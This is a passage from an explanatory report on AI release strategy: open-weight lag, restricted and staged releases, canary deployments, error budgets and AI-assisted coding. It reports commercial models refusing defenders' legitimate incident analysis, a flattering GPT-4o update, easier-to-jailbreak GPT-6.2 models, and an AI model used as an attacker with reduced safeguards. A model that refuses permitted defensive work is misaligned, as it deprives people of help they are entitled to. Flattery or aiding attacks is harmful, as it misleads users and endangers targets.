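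The two organisations also report different trends. AISI's figure for the cyber lag has fallen; it was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's average for general capability has risen slightly, from three months over 2023 to 2025. Both could be right, since a developer's models can improve faster at programming and hacking than at other tasks.

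Epoch AI's figure may understate the true lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Its index also omits models with too few public results, and a developer that holds back its best model for safety reasons may publish few results for it. AISI's results may slightly overstate the lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

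A short lag can also coexist with a large gap in capability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The lag measures how long ago the leading models reached 51, so it does not predict when an open-weight model will reach 60, which could take much longer if the leaders have just made an unusual jump.

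AISI saw two such jumps in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat them. At that lag, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder reports that in one test, which used 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the leading American models averaged about 76%, while Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model at such work, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Later in 2026, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model to match Mythos within months.

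According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. "Rarely more than" suggests an upper limit, so his figure does not contradict an average of four months. Amodei also compares countries, whereas Epoch AI compares open-weight models with all others, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

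None of these figures shows how large a lead needs to be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington that question about America's lead over China and got no clear answer. For cyber defence, a rough answer is that the lead is long enough if defenders can repair most of the flaws the new model finds before attackers have a model that finds them too.

### What defenders can do with the lag

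Consider a hypothetical flaw in a million computers. A new closed model finds it, the software's maker issues a repair the same day, and the number of unrepaired machines halves every 60 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is

2^(−*t*/60).

After 120 days, about the short end of AISI's range, 25% of the machines are still exposed. After 210 days, about the long end, about 9% are. If an open-weight model then lets many more people find the flaw, they have 250,000 targets after 120 days and 88,000 after 210 days, so the extra three months protect 162,000 machines.

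The repair rarely comes out on the first day, and some machines never get it. The table shows how each problem changes the result.

| Hypothetical case | Exposed after 120 days | Exposed after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| Repair available at once | 25% | 9% |
| Repair available after 60 days | 50% | 18% |
| Repair available at once, but a fifth of machines never get it | 40% | 27% |

In the last case, waiting longer helps less and less, because the exposed share can't fall below 20%. Machines running the three old Node.js lines that will never get a Brotli fix are among those that stay exposed. Brotli's own fix went unreleased for 236 days, longer than the upper end of AISI's range.

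Defenders' limited capacity became more obvious in October 2026, when researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a report that emergency security teams were overstretched, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. He also expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. Disclosure lets engineers fix more flaws, but each repair takes time from the same group of engineers.

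In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the clearing house had begun receiving and ranking reports, but that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. For judging whether defenders were using the lag, repair times would be more useful than the number of flaws found.

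### Three restricted releases

Restricted release is meant to give defenders that time. The developer gives access only to selected users, or withholds some capabilities from the public version. OpenAI used an early form of restricted release for GPT-2, a model it announced in February 2019 that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, university researchers studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI.

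OpenAI's delay in releasing the largest GPT-2 model gave researchers time to study misuse and build programs that recognise GPT-2's writing. But nobody could fix readers' willingness to believe fluent text. In August 2019, two computer science graduates released their own copy of the model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone able to use that copy could get around OpenAI's restriction more than two months before the official release. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay helped or that the original fear was exaggerated.

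When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had a clearer use for the time gained by restricting release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so the restriction had no end date.

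Some repairs came quickly. Mozilla said that a single new version of Firefox, released that April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But Anthropic said at the launch that over 99% of the flaws the model had found across all software remained unpatched. Bloomberg also reported within weeks that, despite the restricted release, a small group had gained unauthorized access to the model through one of Anthropic's contractors.

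Other developers limited what Anthropic could achieve alone. Sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its customers. AISI counts the model's advance in cyber capability, like Mythos Preview's, among the largest it has seen. Firms outside Glasswing, and some attackers, soon had something much better than the models of the previous winter, although GPT-5.5 had safeguards and ran on OpenAI's servers, so its release was not the same as publishing Mythos.

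OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September 2026 but restricted access to its full cyber capabilities. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced requests about attacking software, while a small group of selected testers got the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen that access in stages. This has a clear advantage over withholding the whole model, because customers who wanted help with tasks like spreadsheets lost nothing.

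Restricted release hindered security researchers outside the chosen group, more so after GPT-6.2 tightened the restrictions in November. Because the GPT-6.2 models were also easier to jailbreak, the restrictions may hinder an honest researcher who accepts a refusal more than a persistent attacker.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's paper turns this worry into a mathematical model that divides the people who might use a dual-use capability into three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as states and organised criminals, can seek a substitute if a developer withholds its model, by stealing or distilling one, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign release. *Opportunistic attackers* will use the capability only if it is easy to get. *Defenders* are the many people who maintain and protect software, often with little money.

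Suppose that adversaries acquire an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. The average wait is then 1/λ, and the chance that a group still lacks the capability after *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*).

Commey's illustrative rates for acquiring a withheld capability are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year of withholding, adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking the capability, and defenders have a 50% chance. If the capability is equally useful to both, publishing the model at the start would therefore have benefited defenders more than adversaries.

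The main result generalises this example. Commey adds up the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years through a discount rate ρ. The total for either group is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)),

which increases with λ. Withholding therefore gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With different rates, the conclusion reverses. If adversaries acquire substitutes at 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries after a year.

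Withholding may be the better policy even when adversaries are faster. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so publication gives them nearly all of it. An attacker may also gain more from it than a defender does. A developer that withholds a model can publish it later, but it can't recall open weights if publishing them turns out to be a mistake.

A middle course is to give defenders the model first and publish it afterwards. This gives a defender a head start only if it puts its protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at a rate μ and have the model to themselves for τ years, the chance of success is

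μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

At Commey's illustrative rate for selected defenders, μ = 2.5, the average defender needs about five months. The formula then gives a 50% chance of success with a four-month window, 63% with seven months and 72% with no time limit. If defenders are much slower (μ = 0.5) and adversaries much faster (λ_S = 4), a one-year window gives only an 11% chance. Commey therefore recommends tying the window to tested repairs and protected systems instead of a date.

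With the paper's starting values, the defender-first policy performs slightly better than immediately publishing open weights with safeguards. Permanent restriction is clearly worse, and publication with few safeguards is worst. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44% of them, the defender-first policy in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and publication with few safeguards in 7%.

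Those percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data. With wider ranges, permanent restriction was best in 32% of cases and safeguarded open weights in 33%. The results also depended heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse, with permanent restriction best in 2.5% of cases where such misuse was lowest and 38% where it was highest.

The model's assumptions also limit what it can show about current releases. In the model, each group finds its substitute independently and either has the capability or lacks it. But when Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters, attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. After such a release, the outcome depends on how quickly each group can put the released system to use. In an extension that allows for different delays, Commey finds that publishing at once is better than the defender-first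 policy only if defenders are quicker than sophisticated adversaries.

The Hugging Face breach is a real case of defenders losing access to AI models at a bad moment. The company's response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, which their safeguards treated as an attack. The attacker itself was an OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records private.

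This does not prove that safeguards do more harm than good. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much harm they cause, and Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models. It also advised defenders to keep a tested model of their own as a backup. A developer could meet the same need by approving emergency responders in advance and recording what they do.

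### Adaptation and the case for open release

Bernardi and colleagues argue that limits on AI systems will become less effective whichever side is right about delay. As training gets cheaper, a government would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps eventually individuals. Some developers will omit safeguards, and some countries will let them. The limits also block good uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of viruses to hinder terrorists also hinders medical students.

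They therefore want society to do more to *adapt*, meaning to reduce the harm from a capability that people already have. They describe three kinds of measure, each acting at a different stage. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. A company can *avoid* some attacks by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find. It can *defend* against the rest by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can *remedy* the breach by limiting the damage that follows. For an attack on a power station, a remedy might be spare equipment and a plan for rapid repair.

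The access effect supports this argument, since a capability that only large developers can afford today will become affordable to others. But adaptation takes time, and Bernardi and colleagues present it as a complement to limits on AI systems. A restriction that delays attackers by six months is much more useful if companies spend those months replacing old software, because otherwise it only postpones the same attacks.

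Adaptation also strengthens the case for open release. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep its data private, adapt the model to its work and stay on a version that no developer can withdraw. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and small defenders can build tools without a large company's permission. Commey's model also gives weight to the variety of defenders, because volunteers who know an obscure program can protect code that a central team would never examine.

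Supporters also argue that a release should be judged against what people can already get. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. It found that another open-weight model already scored about as well, and concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it can miss risk that builds up over many. If ten developers in turn each add a little to what the last one published, the combined increase may be large even though each step is small.

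### Why biology is different

Early access to a better model helps defenders most where repairs are quick. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, observe that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Attackers often have an advantage because they need only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. In software, defenders can partly offset this by using the better model first to find weaknesses and sending repairs to millions of machines overnight.

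Some software repairs are also slow. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that in late 2026, after advances in breaking codes, eight technology companies and the American government urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Replacing encryption means changing both ends of every connection that uses it, so a lead of a few months would cover only the start of the work. thezvi considers such discoveries a reason to be glad that closed American models are well ahead.

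Biological threats are harder still to defend against because there is no equivalent of a software patch. If a model helps someone make a more dangerous virus, scientists have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Regulators authorised the first covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, since most vaccines take years, but it was still longer than AISI's seven months. Defenders also may not know which virus to prepare for.

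Pilz and colleagues similarly say that some fields may greatly favour attackers, even if defenders have better models. Defenders can still act beforehand, for example by checking orders for custom DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. But releasing a biological capability to defenders first and to everyone soon afterwards would give defenders little usable time. That makes the case for lasting restriction stronger in biology than in software, provided the model does help people do dangerous work.

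Hong and colleagues tested that condition in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

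These percentages represent about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have nearly erased the difference. A rough 95% range for AI's effect runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubles a novice's chance of finishing. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

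The trial is better evidence than a written test, because handling cells requires skills that a model can describe but can't perform for the user. It ran in the summer of 2025, using models available more than a year before GPT-6 Astra. It also tested only novices. A biologist who already has those skills might gain more from a model's advice, or might not need it.

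## How gradual release limits the damage of failures

Besides restricting who can use a new capability, a developer can limit how many people use a new version at first, so that a fault affects few users before engineers find it. Software companies have long released ordinary programs this way. The method works best for faults that are common, show up quickly and are easy to count, but many of the faults that worry people about AI are rare, slow to appear and hard to count.

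### From a hidden trial to everyone

A cautious release starts with a *shadow* run. Engineers copy real requests to the new version while users keep getting the old version's answers. They compare the two versions' crashes, response times and running costs, and look at where the answers differ. If the new version crashes more often or takes too long, they stop the release before any user has received its answers.

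A shadow run can't show how users would react to the new version. In a chat, the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer, so the new version has to continue a conversation it would not have had. Agents are even harder to run this way, because engineers have to block the new version's actions or simulate their results so that no action is carried out twice.

The next step is a *canary release*, named after the birds that warned miners of poisonous gas. Engineers send a small share of real traffic to the new version for a limited time and then evaluate it. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* calls the part of the service with the new version the canary and the rest the control. Both handle requests during the same hours, so a busy evening or a network problem affects both and doesn't make only the new version look worse.

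Part of the evaluation can be automated. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that compares important measurements during a change. The release may then go ahead, be rolled back or wait for a person to decide. If it goes ahead, engineers widen it in steps, perhaps to 10% of traffic, then 50%, then 100%, repeating the comparison at each step. They keep monitoring after the last step because some faults appear only under full load.

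If developers find a fault, they can do a *rollback*, which returns users to the previous version. This is quick only if the old version is still available and can read the data the new one has written. A rollback can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

### What a 1% canary can detect

Suppose a service handles 1 million requests a day, of which 0.5% fail, and a new version would raise the failure rate to 1%. A canary release that gets 1% of the traffic receives 10,000 requests a day. The old version would fail on about 50 of them and the new one on about 100. A count of 50 typically varies by about seven, so 100 stands out. If the engineers stop the release whenever the day's count exceeds 70, they will wrongly stop fewer than one in 200 harmless releases and miss fewer than one in 200 that double the failure rate.

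The day's trial costs 50 extra failures. Giving the new version to everyone for that day would have cost 5,000.

A slight decline is much harder to detect. If the failure rate rose only to 0.52%, the canary would have about 52 failures a day instead of 50. Nobody would notice that, but full release would bring 200 extra failures a day. A 1% canary would have to run for nearly four months before the difference reached three times the usual chance variation, while a 10% canary would need about 12 days.

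The canary catches almost no rare faults. A fault that affects one request in a million would appear on average once every 100 days in the 1% canary and once a day after full release. By the rule of three, the canary would have to run for 300 days to have a 95% chance of catching it. The table shows how much harm a fault could do each day, and which faults could be detected, as the release widens.

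| Traffic on the new version | Extra failures a day from the common fault | Chance that the one-in-a-million fault appears that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 500 | 10% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 39% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 63% |

The common fault should never get past the release stage in the first row. The engineers depend on monitoring after full release to catch the rare fault, and on a rollback that still works at that point.

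New Relic, which sells monitoring software, describes a three-way balance between how long a canary runs, how large it is and how many things engineers measure. Adding measurements can reveal more faults, but it also causes more false alarms. If engineers check 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

In *You're already running canary servers*, Keleher prefers a few loose limits and a concrete rule, such as 50,000 successful requests without a server error. By the rule of three, that result puts the error rate below 0.006%. The rule suits only a service that almost never has server errors. A service that normally fails 0.5% of the time would have about 250 failures in 50,000 requests, so even a good release would not pass.

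There is little controlled evidence on how many failures canary releases prevent. Google Cloud reports that Waze, a navigation company, estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The estimate is plausible, but it appears in a post promoting a release tool, and other services may have a different mix of faults.

### The error budget

Monitoring can also determine whether a team may release anything. Google's approach to running services, called *site reliability engineering*, starts from a target below 100%, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% is the *error budget*, the amount of failure allowed in a period. With this target, a service may be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up those minutes, new releases stop.

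Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* applies the rule to the preceding four weeks. A team that has exceeded its budget halts changes and releases, except for security fixes and the most urgent repairs. Without the security exception, a freeze could delay a finished fix, much as happened with Brotli.

Stopping releases makes sense because releases cause many outages. Google Cloud (2018) lists them among the top causes at Google. Agreeing on the rule beforehand also avoids an argument between programmers who want to launch a feature and on-call engineers who want to wait. Other companies use the same method. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* explains that the company, which hosts programmers' code, has promised customers a level of availability in its contracts, so missing the target can lose it money and damage its reputation.

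Ordinary faults use up part of the error budget before any release goes wrong. In a hypothetical case from Google Cloud, a service with a 99.9% target normally fails 0.05% of the time, which is half of the 0.1% its budget allows. Reliability engineers get an automatic alert when the target is at risk, and they call in the developers if they can't protect the target alone. If the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause, the engineers block releases.

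The service with 1 million requests a day already fails on 0.5% of them, so it could not promise a 99.9% success rate. If it promises 99.4%, it can have 180,000 failures in 30 days. Its usual faults account for 150,000, which leaves 30,000. If the bad version went to everyone, its 5,000 extra failures a day would use up that remainder in six days. A one-day canary would use 50, so the team could test many bad versions in a month and still keep its promise.

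### When a wrong answer looks like a success

Before running a canary, an AI developer has to decide what counts as a failure and find a way to count it. Error codes reveal many web server failures, such as a page that doesn't load. But when a chatbot invents a court case, its answer arrives promptly with a success code, so the error charts don't show the failure.

A team could track failures by counting customers' complaints. Suppose the failures in the running example are wrong answers and customers report one in 50 of them. The 1% canary would then yield about one report a day from the old version and two from the new one, which is too small a difference to tell the versions apart.

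The developer could have another model grade the answers. Suppose the grader catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of right ones. In a day's 10,000 answers, it would flag about 239 if they came from the old version and 278 if they came from the new one. Flags would rise by only 16% even though the number of wrong answers had doubled, because most of the flagged answers are right. A person might grade more accurately, but checking all 10,000 answers in the canary at a minute each would take 167 hours.

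Engineers usually keep a user on one version throughout a conversation, so the canary's 10,000 requests might come from only 500 people. The requests are then not independent, so the count varies more by chance than the earlier calculation assumed.

Testing a change on a small share of traffic reveals little without a good measure of quality. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 first affected 0.8% of one model's requests, close to the size of a 1% canary release, and the company's own tests missed it. Some measures can even improve as a model gets worse. For example, people in a small trial liked the GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering.

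The parties may also disagree about what counts as a failure. When a model refuses to explain how a piece of malware works, a security researcher gets a bad answer, while the developer may consider the refusal a success. An error budget also treats failures as interchangeable, which is reasonable for pages that don't load but less so for AI systems, whose failures differ much more in severity. A team would need separate limits for the worst failures, and it would rarely see enough of them in a canary to judge them.

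### Whether frequent releases are more stable

Automated tests, canaries and quick rollbacks make it easier to release often. Many engineers believe that frequent small releases are also more stable. Much of the evidence comes from DORA, a research programme that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. In its 2019 survey, the best group of teams deployed 208 times as often as the weakest group, yet its changes were only one-seventh as likely to fail.

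Small releases make it easier to find the change that caused a failure. If a team releases 50 changes together and something breaks, any of them could be the cause, whereas a team that releases them one at a time knows at once which change to undo.

Splitting work into smaller releases also makes a team look more reliable, because the failure rate per release falls even though the code contains just as many faults. The single large release has a 39% chance of failing, while each of the 50 small ones has a 1% chance. DORA's stability measures are also shares of deployments. The *change fail rate* is the share that need immediate repair, and the *rework rate* is the share that are unplanned and follow an incident.

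DORA's surveys also can't show that releasing more often makes a given team more stable. Thorough automated tests can let a team release daily and rarely break anything, but a team that releases daily without them might break things every day.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth". The researchers surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers and sorted them into seven groups. Two of the groups, with about 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable, so a team can have both. But another 15% were stable and rather slow, and DORA presents one group as a warning against speed without stability even though it describes that group as releasing slowly.

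The same survey found that AI-assisted development was linked to higher speed and lower stability. RedMonk (2025) points out that it had been linked to lower speed a year earlier, and to lower stability in both years. Google Cloud (2025) explains that AI increases the number of changes and exposes weaknesses in teams without strong tests and quick feedback. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that there is always pressure to move faster, and "then stability kind of comes second".

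DORA has commercial sponsors, and Google sells both AI programming tools and services for releasing software. The finding about instability runs against that commercial interest, which makes it somewhat more believable. It still relies on people's reports about their own work. At least 90% of respondents used AI, so the survey mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones.

In a 2026 report on whether AI-assisted development pays for itself, DORA expects productivity and stability to fall at first, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026). This happens as people learn the tools, spend more time checking code, and overload the testing and approval stages. DORA considers the decline normal. A firm that accepts this explanation should set a date by which stability has to recover, because otherwise the explanation would fit a decline of any length.

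Two studies led by Hao He at Carnegie Mellon University used records of actual work instead of surveys. One of them, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and the code's complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed up.

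Most of the extra warnings appeared because there was more code. The Cursor study measured how hard the code would be to maintain and did not count outages, so it supports DORA's finding only indirectly. It also ended in August 2025, and the tools have improved since. Google funded part of the work through research awards and computing credits.

The later study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI. Output was measured in *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as before the order. The researchers compared developers with colleagues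 whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and they attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. However, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic review grew from about 19% to 84%.

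The steady share of reversals is reassuring, but the company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, so the number of reversals could have grown almost as much. A team also reverses only the mistakes it notices, and fewer people were now looking for them. He and his colleagues say that their measures miss defects, outages and maintenance problems. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It did not limit spending on AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable place to try them.

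Individual changes seem to have grown in both of He's studies. The Cursor projects added more lines on average without a clear rise in the number of recorded changes, and the median pull request at the company went from 35 lines to 61. The older argument favored small, frequent changes. With AI, changes have become larger as well as more frequent, so DORA's earlier findings are a weak basis for expecting stability.

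Other projects also seem to lack time for review. In the open-source work that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that, in records from 22,000 developers, the median review time for pull requests had risen by 441% and signs of instability had worsened. Faros sells tools for measuring such problems, so its figures need independent confirmation.

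Some companies have responded by strengthening the later stages of a release. After using AI to more than double its monthly code changes, Spotify revised its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that CloudKitchens puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary. They credit careful human inspection for the lack of any decline in code quality so far, but doubt that inspection alone will be enough as AI writes more of the code.

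These studies concern software written with AI. Splitting a release into small parts is harder when the product is itself a model. A developer can release 50 code changes one by one, but cannot undo one effect of a training round while keeping the rest.

### Learning from release

OpenAI makes a broader argument for gradual release, which it calls *iterative deployment*. In 2023 it argued that developers cannot foresee all the ways people will use or misuse a system, so they have to learn from real use. Releasing a series of steadily more capable models gives them repeated chances to correct mistakes while the stakes are lower. It also lets the public and governments experience AI and adapt to it, whereas developing AI in secret and then making one large release would leave them unprepared.

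By 2025 OpenAI was contrasting gradual release with its caution over GPT-2, when it had expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expected a continuous series of improvements, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. The argument for gradual release depends on that continuity. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not do at all, such as break into a well-defended network, developers can learn little from the predecessor about how people will misuse the new ability.

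Even with steady progress, a developer can learn from a mistake in time only if the harm is visible, prompt and limited. Some harms are irreversible. Withdrawing a model doesn't return the records that a thief has stolen with its help. A canary release to 1% of users cuts the harm from ordinary faults by a factor of 100, but it doesn't reduce the harm that a single determined user can do. If 200 of a service's users are criminals, there is an 87% chance that a random 1% of users includes at least one of them, and that person can use the model as often as the account allows.

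Other harms appear too late for a canary release to detect. A programmer may accept code with a hidden security flaw during the release and be counted as a satisfied customer, but an attacker may find the flaw two years later.

Harm to people who don't use the system may never appear in the developer's monitoring data. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email has no button for reporting the model that wrote it, and the fraudster who used the model has no reason to report it.

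Developers can deal with part of this by choosing the first users deliberately rather than at random, monitoring for longer and giving outsiders a way to report harm. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment might shift as models grew more powerful, and said that it would then change its plans for continuous deployment. Its argument for gradual release is strong for faults like flattery or clumsy refusals, because a developer can see them within days and reverse them. The argument is much weaker for help with a biological weapon, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

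### Approving medical updates in advance

Medical regulators have had to reconcile frequent software updates with the risk of irreversible harm to patients. In the United States, software that reads medical scans can count as a medical device. When it does, the manufacturer ordinarily needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness before making it. If a model improves with every new batch of scans, repeated reviews could delay better versions by months.

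In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes to a device together with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*. According to the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

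The manufacturer of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans of adults might plan to retrain it each year so that it also works with new scanners. In the plan, the manufacturer would specify the training scans and reserve 1,000 others, all from patients who had strokes, for testing. The new version would have to flag at least 92% of the test scans and raise no more false alarms than the old one. If it failed, hospitals would keep the version they have. The manufacturer would need a new review to use the program on children, because the FDA would not have considered that use.

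This arrangement has an advantage over a canary because the manufacturer agrees the pass mark with an outside body before it knows the result and before any patient depends on the new version. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to give notice if an updated device doesn't work as planned. A general chatbot would be much harder to approve this way, because nobody could list the right answers to everything people ask it. The stroke program has only one purpose, and doctors can establish whether each test patient had a stroke.

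As with other upgrades, a new version could reach the pass mark and still misread some scans that the old version read correctly. A plan could therefore also require the manufacturer to compare both versions scan by scan and to tell hospitals where the new one does worse.

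## Choosing between a new system and a proven one

A customer may do better to keep its current system, even when a developer has tested a new one and released it gradually, because the customer's staff already know how to work around the current system's faults.

### A limited supply of novelty

In *Choose Boring Technology*, McKinley (2015) suggests a rule of thumb for software engineers, in which a company imagines it has about three "innovation tokens". Each unfamiliar component, such as a new kind of database, uses up one token, and the company won't get more for a long time. Engineers know what an established tool can do and, more importantly, how it fails, while a new tool has more faults that nobody has thought to look for. Somebody also has to monitor, test and repair every tool for years, which is nearly always a far greater burden than the inconvenience of building with a less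 suitable one.

At Etsy, an online marketplace where McKinley had worked, engineers built a feed of users' activity with tools the company already ran, although a specialised database might have made the job easier. They then neglected the feed for several years while its use grew twentyfold, and it kept working because it ran on a platform that the rest of the company shared. In its early years, by contrast, Etsy had hired Python programmers and then found work for them to do in Python, which created an extra layer of software that took years to remove.

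Sometimes, though, a familiar tool can't do the job. Etsy's engineers judged it impractical to write a full search engine in PHP, their usual programming language, so they added a separate search program called Solr. McKinley accepts such exceptions, but he advises a team to ask first how it would solve the problem without adding anything, and to write down what makes that so difficult. If the new tool overlaps with an old one, the team should commit to moving the old tool's work to the new one by a set date.

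The blog post *against innovation tokens* (2024) argues that novelty is the wrong thing to ration, since some new tools exist to reduce the work of running old ones. It attributes more of the extra work to using different tools together. A team that writes one component in the language Haskell and everything else in Ruby has used only one token, but it needs two sets of skills, tests and release procedures. It might have been better off using Haskell throughout, even though that looks less cautious. A firm that keeps an old system running beside a new AI agent takes on the same kind of extra work.

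AI models also fit the rule badly because they don't stay around long enough to become boring. A firm can run the same database for 20 years and learn how it behaves, but the developer of a hosted model may retire it soon after customers have discovered where it goes wrong. The firm can still keep everything around the model stable, including its test cases, the permissions it grants the model and its procedure for correcting mistakes.

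For an AI system, four questions about the particular job are therefore more useful than a count of tokens. Is the gain over the present system large? Will somebody catch an error before it does harm? Can the firm undo the error afterwards? Can it replace the new part without rebuilding everything connected to it? Errors are a small risk when an agent drafts product descriptions for an editor, who reads each draft and can correct a published one. They are a serious risk when an agent permanently deletes old customer files, even if its average score is high, because nobody catches a wrong deletion beforehand and the firm can't undo it.

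### Waiting, piloting or deploying

These questions leave out the possibility that next year's model will be much better. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm choosing between deploying AI now, running a limited pilot and waiting. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies, and discloses that he may hold investments the subject could affect. The paper is a September preprint, and its numerical examples are illustrations, not estimates.

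The model has two periods. In either period, using AI is worth

*A* × *k* × *m*,

where *m* is the quality of the AI available (the frontier), *k* is the firm's ability to use it, and *A* is the importance of the task. Full deployment costs *I*, which the firm can't recover. Today's frontier is *m₀*, the firm's present ability is *k₀*, and the later frontier *M* is uncertain.

A firm that waits sees *M* and then deploys only if that is profitable. A firm that runs a pilot pays a smaller cost *p* and earns nothing yet, but its ability rises by *ℓ* before it makes the same later choice. A firm that deploys now earns today's value at once, but in the second period it benefits from only a share *ρ* of the progress made since. *ρ* is close to 1 if the firm can swap in a new model without rebuilding the system, and close to 0 if it has built everything around the peculiarities of one model.

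With a discount factor *δ* for later earnings, and *d* for whatever the firm learns from full deployment, the expected values are:

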